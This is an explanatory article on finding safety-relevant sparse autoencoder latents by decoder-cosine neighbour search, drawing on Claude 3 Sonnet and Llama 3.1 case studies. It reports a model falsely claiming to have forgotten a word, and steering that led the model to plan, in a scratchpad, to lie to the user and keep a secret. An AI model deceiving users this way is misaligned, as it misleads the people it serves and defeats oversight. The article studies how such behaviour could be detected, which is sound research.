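# Finding safety-relevant sparse autoencoder latents by searching the neighbours of a known latent

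## How a neighbour search works and how to score it

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that splits the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into parts that people can hope to interpret. Each part, called a latent, is active on some text and inactive on the rest. In good cases it corresponds to a single idea, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code or keeping secrets. AI safety researchers would like to know which latents relate to deception, hidden aims or dangerous knowledge, but there are too many to read one by one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the largest had about 34 million latents.

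A neighbour search is one way to reduce the number of latents to examine. It starts from a latent that somebody already understands, called the seed, and lists the latents that push the model's activity in nearly the same direction. The search takes little compute, and its value depends on how often it finds useful latents that other searches miss and how often it returns latents with only a superficial link to the seed. Nobody seems to have measured the first rate directly, so the evidence comes mostly from researchers who searched this way for other purposes and reported part of what they found.

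### From an activation to a sum of latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents each token by a long list of numbers called the activation, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Templeton and colleagues start from the hypotheses that models represent concepts as directions in this space, and that they fit in more concepts than there are dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. If both hold, any one activation is roughly a sum of a few concept directions, and the task is to recover which ones and how much of each.

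The autoencoder does this in two steps. The encoder takes the activation x and computes, for every latent i, how active that latent is:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the latent's encoder vector and cᵢ an offset, both learned in training. A result of zero means that the latent is silent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents:

x̂ = b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + f_F(x) d_F

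The vector b is a fixed bias, F is the number of latents, and dᵢ is the decoder vector of latent i, the direction that the latent adds when it is active. Training reduces both the squared distance between x and x̂ and a penalty on the latents' activations. The penalty makes the autoencoder sparse by driving most latents to zero on any given token. The full set of an autoencoder's latents is called a dictionary. In all three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on the average token. Some other designs keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero.

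Doubling the length of a decoder vector while halving the latent's activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so training could reduce a penalty on activations alone by lengthening the decoder vectors. Templeton and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by the length of its decoder vector before penalising it. This matters for the search because length and activation are interchangeable, so latents' contributions are distinguished by the direction of their decoder vectors.

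The reconstruction is approximate. It explained at least 65% of the variance of Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, and a search over latents can't find what it leaves out. A concept can also lack a latent of its own. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

### Ranking by cosine similarity

The measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two decoder vectors:

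cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = (dᵢ · dⱼ) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. To run the search, a researcher picks a seed vector and scales it and every decoder vector to length one, so that the cosine similarity equals the dot product. The researcher then takes the dot product of the seed with each decoder vector, sorts the results from high to low, and reads the text that activates each of the first k latents. The seed can be the decoder vector of a single latent, an average of several, or any other vector in the same space.

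Comparing one latent with all 32,768 latents in a 4,096-dimensional dictionary takes about 134 million multiplications, which a laptop can do easily. The search requires no text and no copy of the language model. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), which studies decoder geometry across five model families, reports that its analyses take seconds per dictionary.

The search uses only each latent's decoder vector, because that vector determines what the latent adds, while the encoder vector determines when the latent is active. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask) gives a further reason, which it credits to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Encoder weights also screen out interference from other latents, which shifts them away from the direction of the concept itself. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found encoder and decoder vectors 24 to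 50 degrees apart.

Zhang and Wang also give a geometric argument for using decoder vectors rather than encoder vectors. Activations cluster around a common mean direction, so an encoder vector near that mean would make its latent active on almost all text. Training therefore pushes encoder vectors to roughly 90 degrees from the mean, regardless of the concept's direction. However, their own measurements put decoder vectors at about the same angle, which weakens the argument. The difference in what the two vectors do is a better reason to use the decoder.

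Latents with similar decoder vectors usually activate similarly. Bussmann and Leask report that, among similar latents, decoder cosine similarity correlates highly with a measure of whether two latents are active on the same text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched latents from two dictionaries and found that most pairs with similar decoder vectors also had similar encoder vectors, but a smaller group did not.

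That smaller group can matter a good deal. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, a small open language model, Zhang and Wang found two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.74 but an encoder cosine of 0.21. One is active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In the sample they were active 316 and 57 times, but together only 7 times. Across a wider set of pairs with closely aligned decoder vectors, 21.5% were active at largely separate positions. A neighbour search can therefore find safety-relevant latents that text chosen to activate the seed could miss. But it can also return latents that are rarely or never active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that training can put a decoder vector in the right place while the matching encoder almost never activates the latent. Even a dead latent, one that never activates on a large sample of text, has a direction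 and can appear in the list.

### How high is a high cosine?

Random vectors in thousands of dimensions typically have cosines close to zero. For two random vectors of length one, the cosine is a sum of d terms with random signs, each about 1/d in size, so its size is typically about √d × 1/d, or 1/√d. For d = 4,096, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.016 around zero. Even the best match in a large random dictionary has a small cosine, because the maximum of n draws from a bell curve grows only like √(2 ln n) times the standard deviation. Among 32,768 random latents, the closest one to a seed would have a cosine of about 0.07.

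*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) measured the cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. At the layer examined, the values were well above the random level, and some autoencoders had between 10 and 100 latents whose similarity to their nearest neighbour exceeded 0.97. Such near-copies can fill the top of a neighbour list without adding anything new.

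A score above chance shows that two latents share some direction, but not that they share the part the searcher cares about. Bussmann and Leask took a latent that is active on "make sure" from a dictionary of 1,536 latents for GPT-2 small, an early open model, and looked for its closest matches in a dictionary of 768 latents at the same layer. The top three scored 0.35, 0.30 and 0.30, well above the 0.13 or so that the rule above gives for the best of 768 random latents in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. Yet the first is about "suggest", "note" and "report", the second about "surely" and "probably", and the third about protection, security and privacy.

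Bussmann and Leask concluded that the small dictionary had no counterpart to the "make sure" latent. On text where that latent was active, the small dictionary's reconstruction got markedly worse, by about twice as much as the larger dictionary's. By contrast, two latents that are both active on the word "with" scored 0.99. A ranking always has a top three, even when none of the results is relevant. Bussmann and Leask set the threshold between familiar and new latents at 0.7, and called the choice somewhat arbitrary.

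### Why a superficial neighbour can come first

Suppose that activations have just three perpendicular components: secrecy, dialogue and code. The seed is a latent for secrets in conversation, so it mixes secrecy and dialogue. One candidate is a latent for secrecy in code, such as hidden instructions in a program. The other candidate is a latent for dialogue alone.

| Latent | Secrecy | Dialogue | Code | Cosine with seed |
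|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed: secrets in dialogue | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Pure dialogue | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Secrecy in code | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.48 |

All three vectors have length one. The code-secrecy latent scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 from the secrecy component it shares with the seed, and the dialogue latent scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 from the shared dialogue component. For someone interested in secrecy, the useful latent therefore ranks below the useless one, even though secrecy is the larger part of the seed. This happens because cosine similarity gives every shared component the same weight, whether or not it relates to secrecy.

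In this example, a seed with a secrecy component above about 0.86 would reverse the order. Averaging seeds can also reverse it. Suppose we add a fourth perpendicular component, for letters, and a second seed, for secrets in letters, with 0.8 on secrecy and 0.6 on letters. When we average the two seeds, the secrecy component stays at 0.8, while the dialogue and letters components halve. Scaled to length one, the average has a cosine of 0.53 with the code-secrecy latent and 0.33 with the dialogue latent.

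Real decoder vectors don't have named components, so nobody can do this calculation for an actual dictionary. Researchers have to inspect the neighbours and judge them instead.

### Maps of the dictionary

Researchers often view a dictionary as a flat map instead of a list, usually with UMAP. To keep neighbours together on the map, UMAP first links each point to its nearest neighbours in the full space. It then moves the points on a plane until the layout settles, with neighbours attracting each other and all points repelling each other.

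*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by 21 specialists, warns that the distance between two clusters on a two-dimensional map is no guide to their distance in the original space. It advises against any further computation on such maps and treats visible patterns as hypotheses to test by other means. *ScaleMAP* (2026) shows that the size of a cluster in UMAP reflects how many points it contains, not how widely those points spread in the original space.

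Maps of large datasets don't preserve even most of a point's nearest neighbours. Han (2026), in *Quantifying local and global fidelity of nonlinear embeddings*, measured the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that remain among its ten nearest on the map, corrected for chance. UMAP kept about 13% for 60,000 news texts in 768 dimensions and 6.5% for a million text passages. An older method, t-SNE, kept 34% and 25%. These points represented texts, and decoder vectors might keep more or fewer of their neighbours, but dictionaries are often of that size or larger.

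Sometimes the map shows no structure. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), a study of models trained on the gene activity of single cells, applied UMAP to decoder vectors and got shapeless clouds. It attributes this to the vectors being almost perpendicular, with a mean cosine of 0.0007. But a mean that low is compatible with many tight local groups, so the clouds do not prove that no latent had close neighbours. A list ranked by cosine between the full vectors would have shown whether any did. Maps are useful for browsing and for finding regions to examine more closely, but the neighbours themselves should come from the cosines.

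### The rival searches

Whether a neighbour search finds anything new depends on what else one might have done. There are three main alternatives.

In a label search, the searcher looks for latents whose labels match a word or an idea. A language model writes each short label after reading text that activates the latent. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025) describes how Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents, turns the query and the labels into vectors that represent the meaning of sentences and compares them by cosine. This cosine measures how similar two pieces of English are, while the decoder cosine measures how similar two latents' effects on the model are. A search by decoder cosine can therefore find a latent that a label search misses because its label is vague or wrong.

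Activation search runs chosen text through the model and lists the most active latents. Templeton and colleagues, for example, listed the five most active latents on the last token of a prompt. Often the search compares two sets of text, such as honest and dishonest answers, and keeps the latents whose activity differs most between them. Its weakness is that it misses any latent that is inactive on all of the chosen text.

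Attribution search ranks latents by an estimate of their effect on a chosen output, such as the probability of a particular next word. A common estimate is the latent's activation multiplied by the rate at which the output would change if that activation rose slightly. One can check the estimate by steering, which means forcing the latent's activation up or down and seeing how the model's behaviour changes.

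### Two scores

Precision at k is the share of the first k results that are relevant by a stated criterion. Unique yield is the share of inspected results that are relevant and that no other search found. Suppose a researcher reads the first 20 neighbours of a seed and judges 8 of them relevant. Precision at 20 is then 8/20, or 40%. Of those 8, label search had already found 3 and activation search 2, including 1 that both found. The other searches therefore found 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 of the relevant latents, and only the neighbour search found the remaining 4. Unique yield is 4/20, or 20%.

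Unique yield is the score that reflects the method's value, but it is easy to inflate. If the label search stops after one query and ten results, many latents that a second query would have found will count as unique. For a fair comparison, researchers should inspect the same number of latents from each search and report how much effort went into each. With lists this short, changing the judgement on one latent moves either score by five percentage points. Neither score measures how many relevant latents in the dictionary remain undiscovered.

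### Three senses of "safety-relevant"

Both scores depend on what counts as relevant, which in this field can mean at least three things. A latent may be active on text about a dangerous topic, such as lies, weapons or seizures of power. It may be active while the model itself behaves badly. Or steering it may change that behaviour. Templeton and colleagues similarly warn about their own results that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

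"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports separate evidence for what activates a code-error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet and how that latent affects the model's output. The latent was active on misspelt variable names, division by zero and other bugs in several programming languages, but this alone didn't establish its effect. Forcing its activation up on a program with no bug made the model produce an error message. Forcing it down on a faulty program made the model predict the output the program would have given without the fault.

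A latent can pass the steering test and still play no part in the behaviour as it normally occurs. Zhang and Wang took their two Pythia latents, one for "the" and one for possessives, and added each decoder vector to the model's activations at places where neither latent was active. Both additions made the same target word more likely, one in 15 of 18 prompts and the other in 16, although the latents themselves would have had no effect there. Steering shows only the effect of adding a direction, so to show that a latent contributes to bad behaviour, one has to find it active during that behaviour and then see what happens when it is switched off.

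A decoder cosine compares what two latents add to the SAE's output, so it is most relevant to the steering sense and least relevant to whether a neighbour is active when the model misbehaves. The choice of sense can change the score a lot. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that of 20 neighbours, 8 are about deception, 3 are active when the model deceives and 1 changes the deception when used for steering. The same list then has a precision at 20 of 40%, 15% or 5%, depending on the sense used.

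## The neighbours of an inner-conflict latent in Claude 3 Sonnet

Searching a large dictionary by its decoder neighbours goes back to Templeton and colleagues' study of sparse autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic published it in May 2024, when the model was in commercial use, and released it again as a preprint in May 2026. Adam Pearce and Hoagy Cunningham are credited with developing the search. One of the latents the team started from was for inner conflict, which they had noticed while the model was giving a false answer. If the neighbours of a safety-relevant latent tend to be safety-relevant, some should appear near this one. The study describes the neighbourhood and explains how the team found its safety latents, but barely connects the two.

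### Three dictionaries at one layer

The three dictionaries have 1,048,576 (1M), 4,194,304 (4M) and 33,554,432 (34M) latents. The latent for inner conflict is 1M/284095, meaning number 284,095 in the 1M dictionary. All three dictionaries split up activations from the model's middle layer, where Templeton and colleagues expected to find abstract concepts. Because the layer is the same, decoder vectors from all three dictionaries lie in the same space, and the study searches all three for neighbours. A seed from the 1M dictionary can therefore lead to latents which that dictionary lacks. For instance, near a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, the 4M and 34M dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes, while even the closest latents in the 1M dictionary seemed unrelated to earthquakes.

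The larger dictionaries also have a higher proportion of inactive latents. On a sample of ten million tokens, 2% of the latents in the 1M dictionary were never active, compared with 35% in the 4M and 65% in the 34M. That leaves about 12 million working latents in the largest dictionary, and a neighbour search over it has to leave out the other 22 million or so.

Neither the dictionaries' training data nor the public text the team drew its examples from contained conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. A name such as "inner conflict" is therefore based on how the latent behaves on web pages and what look like film subtitles, and applying it to an assistant's replies is a further inference.

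### What lies near inner conflict

The neighbourhood of the Golden Gate Bridge latent is the easiest to check. Its closest neighbours are latents for particular places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. The 1M dictionary has a single San Francisco latent, which splits into eleven narrower ones in the 34M dictionary. Latents for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and Solano County are further away, and those for tourist regions in Europe, such as the Médoc and the Isle of Skye, are further still. Anthropic's public summary of the study also lists latents for the Golden State Warriors, Governor Gavin Newsom and Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*.

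Most of these neighbours concern the same place as the seed, and none of those named is for another bridge. An activation search did find other bridge latents. When the researchers ran the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" through the model and listed the most active latents on the last word, the top five included one for the word "bridge" in several languages and another for the word in the names of particular bridges. The two searches may well return different latents for the same concept, and a neighbour search adds something only if they do. But the researchers named only a handful of the neighbours, and the rest may include other bridges.

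Around an immunology latent (1M/533737), Templeton and colleagues found distinct groups of latents for weakened immune systems, particular diseases, organs, antibodies and vaccines. Another group, well apart from these, represents immunity in the legal and social sense. Its connection to the immunology latent is a shared word or perhaps a broad idea of protection, so it doesn't help someone looking for medical latents. But it might contain the only useful results for someone studying how a model represents escape from punishment.

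The neighbourhood of the inner-conflict latent is more diffuse, and Templeton and colleagues note that it doesn't separate cleanly into clusters. A region about balancing trade-offs sits next to one about opposing principles and legal conflict. A region about emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt is some distance away. Anthropic's summary describes a tidier neighbourhood, mentioning relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22", and its map caption uses the word "clusters". The paper's description is safer to rely on, particularly because the regions come from a two-dimensional map, where the distance between two groups is unreliable.

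Templeton and colleagues write that closeness by cosine similarity "consistently surfaces features that share a related meaning or context". Their evidence is these three neighbourhoods and an online map for browsing others. Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, chose which regions to describe. They report no count of related and unrelated neighbours and no comparison with randomly chosen latents. The claim looks right for the Golden Gate Bridge, but for inner conflict it depends on how loosely one reads "related", since a legal dispute and a guilty conscience have little in common beyond a conflict between two things.

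### How the team found its safety latents

The team mainly searched for latents by writing prompts about a concept and checking which latents were most active on them. On a single prompt, these were often related to punctuation, syntax or particular words, so the team also used sets of prompts, keeping latents that were active on every prompt and dropping those also active on contrasting prompts without the concept. Sometimes a Claude model wrote the prompts, for example on the theme of AIs pretending to be good. To find a latent active on insecure code, the team instead fitted a simple classifier to latent activity on a small collection of secure and vulnerable programs.

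The researchers also used attribution to find latents. In one case, the prompt asked how to make methamphetamine and the model's answer was about to continue with "cannot". The latent with the strongest attribution was a general one for harm, active on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence. With all of these methods, the researchers used automated labels to see at a glance what a latent was probably about.

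Templeton and colleagues give geometry much less credit. They write that it uncovered "some interesting features", give nearest neighbours as an example and refer the reader to the three neighbourhoods, but they don't list or count what it found. An appendix describes 90 latents that may matter for safety, 68 from the 34M dictionary and 22 from the 1M. It doesn't record which search led to which latent, so readers can't work out how many were found only through geometry.

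Indirect evidence suggests that the team either didn't search the inner-conflict neighbourhood for safety latents, or searched it and kept few. The credits list eight people as finders of the safety latents. They include the main developers of the searches by prompt, classifier and attribution, but neither developer of the neighbour search, though the eight could have used their colleagues' tool. The appendix also has no entry for guilt, reluctance, trade-offs or divided loyalty. Its nearest entries are latents for betrayal and sudden unease.

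A side experiment on steering provides a third clue. The team picked seven latents that they could find quickly with one or two example prompts, and in most cases these were the prompts that had originally led them to the latent. The seven include latents for secrecy, sycophancy, code errors and self-improving AI. A neighbour search from a suitable seed might have reached all seven, but it would have found none that a short activation search had missed. Together, the three clues suggest that geometry contributed little to the published list of safety latents. They don't show what a thorough neighbour search would have added.

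### The forgotten word

The researchers found the inner-conflict latent, 1M/284095, through an activation search. They wanted a simple prompt that reliably made Claude 3 Sonnet say something untrue, and found that asking it to forget a word worked. The model can't forget the word, because it remains in the text the model is processing, but it answered that it had. The researchers then looked at the latents active immediately before that answer and noticed this one. Its strongest examples in public text are about people in a quandary, such as someone torn over a personal decision, someone unsure what to think of an arbitration clause, and an enthusiast with mixed feelings about a lawsuit by Apple.

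None of this is about lying, so a label search for "deception" would probably have missed the latent. Templeton and colleagues present it as something they might not have predicted in advance, which is a reason to look at which latents are active rather than search for the ones one expects. But a latent's being active doesn't establish that it affects the model's answer. On a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten whose removal changed the answer most, compared with eight of the ten with the strongest attribution.

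So the team turned to steering. They split the model's activation into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the part the reconstruction misses, set one latent to a chosen value in the reconstruction, added the missing part back unchanged, and ran the rest of the model. When they held the inner-conflict latent at twice its highest observed activation before the final answer, the model revealed the word and wrote that it could not actually forget information. Steering with a latent for openness and honesty (1M/560566) was also enough to produce an accurate answer.

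A latent for secrecy or discreetness (1M/268551) had the opposite effect. The examples that activate it most strongly include covert operations, anonymous donations and secret court orders. Setting the latent to five times its maximum activation led the model to plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. It wrote this plan in a scratchpad, where it could reason before answering.

These results don't establish that inner conflict contributed to the original falsehood, because the study reports no test on this prompt with the latent switched off. The latent's role is harder to interpret because it was active when the model gave a false answer, but increasing its activity produced a true one. The latent may reflect the mismatch between the answer and the word still present in the text. It may instead respond to being asked for something impossible, in which case it would be just as active before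 an honest refusal. Comparing its activity before false and honest answers to the same request would help distinguish these explanations.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a follow-up on the same model, describes the original study's steering experiments as qualitative. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) summarizes the follow-up as finding that steering reduced social biases but worsened performance. A steering effect shown in a chosen example can thus come with side effects that only a wider test would reveal.

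The study doesn't report the cosine similarities between the inner-conflict latent and the latents for honesty and secrecy. All three are in the 1M dictionary, so two dot products would give these similarities, and ranking all the latents by similarity to inner conflict would show whether a search from there would have found either one. This would have been the study's most direct test of the method, since steering had already shown that both latents affect the model's honesty.

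### Which neighbours would an auditor keep?

The paper and the company's summary together list ten themes near the inner-conflict latent: trade-offs, opposing principles, legal conflict, emotional struggle, reluctance, guilt, breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and catch-22. Suppose an auditor looking for signs of deception has a latent for each theme.

If a theme is relevant only when it is active on text about a dangerous topic, few of the ten qualify. Conflicting allegiances is worth counting, since divided loyalty is common in stories of betrayal, and guilt is arguable. The others are ordinary parts of human life and argument, and the seed latent also fails this strict test. Two out of ten would be a poor result, but it shouldn't be read as a precision of 20%, because the themes overlap, some may cover many latents, and the researchers picked them to illustrate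 the region.

If relevance means being active while the model misbehaves, the interesting candidates become reluctance and logical inconsistencies, because the model's claim to have forgotten a word contradicts its context, which still contains the word. The study doesn't report whether any neighbour was active on the forgotten-word prompt. However, fewer than 300 latents are active on an average token, so a patient auditor can read all those active just before the false answer. If that search is complete, it will already include any relevant neighbour, and a neighbour search can't find anything new on that prompt. A neighbour search could still help to sort the list or suggest latents to watch on other prompts. Watching several is sensible because, in a later experiment, deception latents were inactive while a secrecy latent was active.

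Neighbours qualify most easily under the steering sense, partly for the trivial reason that adding a neighbour's decoder vector also moves the activation along the seed's direction, by an amount proportional to their cosine. Suppose the seed, the inner-conflict latent, and one of its neighbours both have a maximum activation of M, and their cosine is 0.5. Steering the seed from zero to twice its maximum adds 2M along its direction, and steering the neighbour from zero to four times its maximum adds the same amount, 4M × 0.5 = 2M. Four times the maximum is well within the range Templeton and colleagues typically tried, which was −10 to 10 times.

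If the model then reveals the forgotten word, the auditor may only have repeated the original experiment with some extra noise. A better test would remove the neighbour's component along the seed and steer with the remainder, which in this example is the neighbour's unit vector minus 0.5 times the seed's. The remainder is perpendicular to the seed, so if the effect persists, the auditor would have a reason to keep the neighbour apart from its similarity to the seed.

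There is also a more hopeful reason to look at neighbours. The team usually had to push latents beyond their observed range to get interesting results. It suspects this is because steering changes one latent at a time, whereas several with related meanings would normally be active together. If so, the neighbours of the inner-conflict latent might include some that are usually active with it, and raising a few of them modestly might have the same effect as setting one latent to an extreme value. The team didn't test this. Latents with similar decoder vectors aren't necessarily active together, so the auditor would also have to check the activations to find those that are.

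### Names taken from the strongest examples

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives reasons to doubt the latents' names, which this section has so far assumed are accurate. Researchers tend to name a latent after the text that activates it most strongly, but most of its activations are much weaker. Reading the study's own graph by eye, the critic estimates that the Golden Gate Bridge latent fits its name in fewer than 10% of its activations. By the study's own rating, text at the latent's median activation is irrelevant to the bridge. An alarm tied to the code-error latent would go off on plenty of text without errors, and raising its threshold would make it miss some real errors.

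The graph comes from a test of four latents. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family, rated about 1,000 activations of each latent on a scale from 0 (text irrelevant to the proposed meaning) to 3 (a clean match). It rated the text behind strong activations as highly consistent with the proposed meanings, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened.

Templeton and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They argue that the largest activations influence the model's behaviour most, and that very weak ones may not mean much. Setting weak activations to zero can make a latent more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. Weak activations are also often somewhat related to the latent's name. For example, the bridge latent is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

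A commenter under the post makes a similar point and suggests weighting activations by their strength. As a made-up example, suppose 10% of a latent's activations fit its name and have an average strength of 10, while the other 90% don't fit and average 0.5. The activations that fit then account for 69% of the total activation (1 of every 1.45 units), so the latent is mostly on topic when weighted by strength, even though most of its activations are off topic.

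The reply works better for steering than for detection. Steering at twice the latent's maximum activation uses it at or beyond the strengths where its name is most reliable, but an auditor watching a model in normal use has to interpret activations of any strength. In the forgotten-word example, Templeton and colleagues don't state how strongly the inner-conflict latent was active before the false answer. If it was weakly active, the name may not describe what the latent was responding to. The specificity test doesn't settle this, because the team chose its four latents for their straightforward meanings and inner conflict wasn't one of them.

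*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found the same pattern in a model that sorts text by topic. One latent's strongest activations relate to nuclear weapons, and its weaker ones seem to be about international conflict in general. Anyone using this latent to detect text about nuclear weapons would also collect a lot of war reporting.

Templeton and colleagues suggest that weak activations may come from interference between latents whose directions aren't perpendicular. Text about Alcatraz adds a direction close to that of the Golden Gate Bridge latent, so the bridge latent will also be slightly active unless the encoder filters this out completely. If this is right, a seed's weak activations and its neighbour list partly reflect the same similarity between directions. Reading examples that moderately activate the inner-conflict latent might then reveal reluctance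 and guilt without a cosine search. Templeton and colleagues didn't compare the two methods, though doing so would take little work.

A latent can also fail by staying inactive on text that matches its name. Templeton and colleagues found this hard to measure. As a basic check, they confirmed that the bridge latent was strongly active on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests latents on newly generated text. To avoid distorting the result, it first drops latents that had fewer than 15 activating samples in two million tokens, or that were active on fewer than 90% of shortened versions of their own examples. Together these filters removed 79% of latents from the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about a million latents. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) warns that a latent can look coherent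 on its top examples and fail on paraphrases of them. An auditor who keeps a neighbour because of its best examples should therefore test it on fresh text before treating its inactivity as evidence that the concept is absent.

Templeton and colleagues present their safety latents as plausibly useful but state that the work doesn't show that any of them are. They also allow that some results might change if a dictionary grouped fine-grained concepts about dishonesty differently. The LessWrong critic tried to check how stable the dictionaries are by taking each of the 22 safety latents from the 1M dictionary and looking in the same appendix for a related one from the 34M dictionary. By the critic's count, 7 had one and 15 didn't. The critic takes this as evidence that the method doesn't find the same latents consistently.

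But the appendix is only a selection, and the critic could match latents only by their short descriptions. One commenter put the chance at 80% that the 34M dictionary held counterparts for at least some of the 15, and thought access to Anthropic's map would be enough to find them. A neighbour search could take each of the 15 as a seed, rank the live latents of the 34M dictionary by cosine similarity to it, and read the closest few. This would find counterparts that the appendix left out or that are labelled in quite different words. If there were no close matches, the critic would have much better evidence than the published list provides.

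## A cluster of latents about threats to humanity in Llama 3.1

Templeton and colleagues described three neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet but didn't say how many latents they examined in each. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) gave the numbers for one neighbourhood in an open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They trained sparse autoencoders at every layer of the model, some with 32,768 latents and some with 131,072. Their seed was a latent from layer 15, about halfway through the model, that is active on text about historical events harmful to humanity.

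The search covered three dictionaries at that layer. Two have 32,768 latents each. One of these keeps only the 50 or so strongest activations on each token, and the other uses a penalty like Anthropic's. The third has 131,072 latents and also keeps about 50 activations per token. The researchers took the six latents closest to the seed in each small dictionary and the 24 closest in the large one, which is about one latent in 5,500 in each case.

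OpenAI's GPT-4o then described each of the 36 latents using the text that most strongly activates that latent. All the descriptions concerned wars, pandemics, natural disasters or other harmful events. On a UMAP plot, latents about large wars occupied one region, while those about climate change, pandemics and financial crises had regions of their own.

### A perfect score by topic

All 36 results were relevant by topic. Chance can't explain this, because most latents in a general dictionary have nothing to do with wars or pandemics. But the theme is loosely defined. One latent in the large dictionary is active only on Brexit, and the closest latent to it in the small dictionaries is a general one for historical movements. Both seem to be among the 36, and if they are, the criterion would cover much of modern history.

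The researchers warn that cosine similarity doesn't directly measure similarity in meaning, and that no principled threshold separates neighbours from other latents. As a baseline, they simulated dictionaries of the same sizes with random vectors. The most similar pair of random vectors had a cosine of only about 0.09 or 0.10, while the least similar pair among the 36 latents had 0.28. This rules out pure chance, but real decoder vectors aren't random, and many unrelated ones may share some direction. A stricter baseline would be how similar other latents in the same dictionary are to their 24th neighbours, which He and colleagues don't report.

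The case is weaker evidence that the search finds anything new. GPT-4o's descriptions established the shared theme, so searching them for "war", "pandemic" or "disaster" would have found most of the 36. Whenever researchers judge relevance by automated labels, a thorough label search can also find every neighbour that counts as relevant. The neighbour search then only saves them from having to think of the right words, which may still be useful, since few people listing threats to humanity would think of financial crises. But to find a relevant latent whose label doesn't show its relevance, somebody has to read the text that activates it and disagree with the label.

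These latents are safety-relevant only in the sense that they are active on text about dangerous subjects. A latent for pandemics is presumably active when a pupil asks about the Black Death, so an auditor can't use its activity to judge whether the model would help someone start an epidemic. The study reports no steering with the 36 latents and no test of whether any is active during bad behaviour. The dictionaries also come from the base version of Llama, which hasn't learned to act as an assistant, but they transfer to the chat version, so somebody could run such a test there.

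The case also doesn't show how often the method works. The researchers chose the seed by hand and had good reason to present a clear example, so they could have published the same result even if the method worked for only one seed in ten.

### One concept, many latents

Search results also depend on how finely the dictionary divides its concepts. In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace a single latent as the dictionary grows. For example, the one San Francisco latent in Claude 3 Sonnet's smallest dictionary becomes two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M. Excluding dead latents, the three dictionaries contain about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million latents, so the number of San Francisco latents in this example grew roughly in proportion to the number of live latents. The ten nearest neighbours of a San Francisco latent might therefore include one for Lake Tahoe in the smallest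 dictionary but only other San Francisco latents in the largest.

This is a reason to lengthen the list as the dictionary grows, as the Llama researchers did when they went from six to 24. It also complicates the scoring, because ten relevant results may all be pieces of one concept.

Splitting accounts for only part of what a larger dictionary adds. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared the two GPT-2 dictionaries in which the "make sure" latent had no close match. In the larger dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) had no close relative among the 768 in the smaller one. Adding such latents to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, so they carried information it lacked. The Llama researchers make the same point about their Brexit latent.

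Their threshold for a close relative was a cosine similarity of 0.7 in GPT-2 but 0.4 in Gemma Scope, so a latent with a similarity of 0.5 would count as new in GPT-2 but not in Gemma Scope.

Leask and colleagues also trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder vectors of a larger GPT-2 dictionary, to break each vector into a few parts. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of a rugby latent included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. The decomposition is approximate, explaining about 55% of the variance of the decoder vectors. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

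These parts are the closest match in a real model to the named components in the earlier example about secrecy. They suggest that two latents may be close partly because their words begin with the same letter, which is one way superficial neighbours could arise.

### When related latents stop being neighbours

A larger dictionary can also separate latents that used to be close. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose that models build their representations from a fixed set of basic directions. A dictionary can represent each direction separately if it has enough latents and enough of them are active at once. Otherwise, it has to mix the directions.

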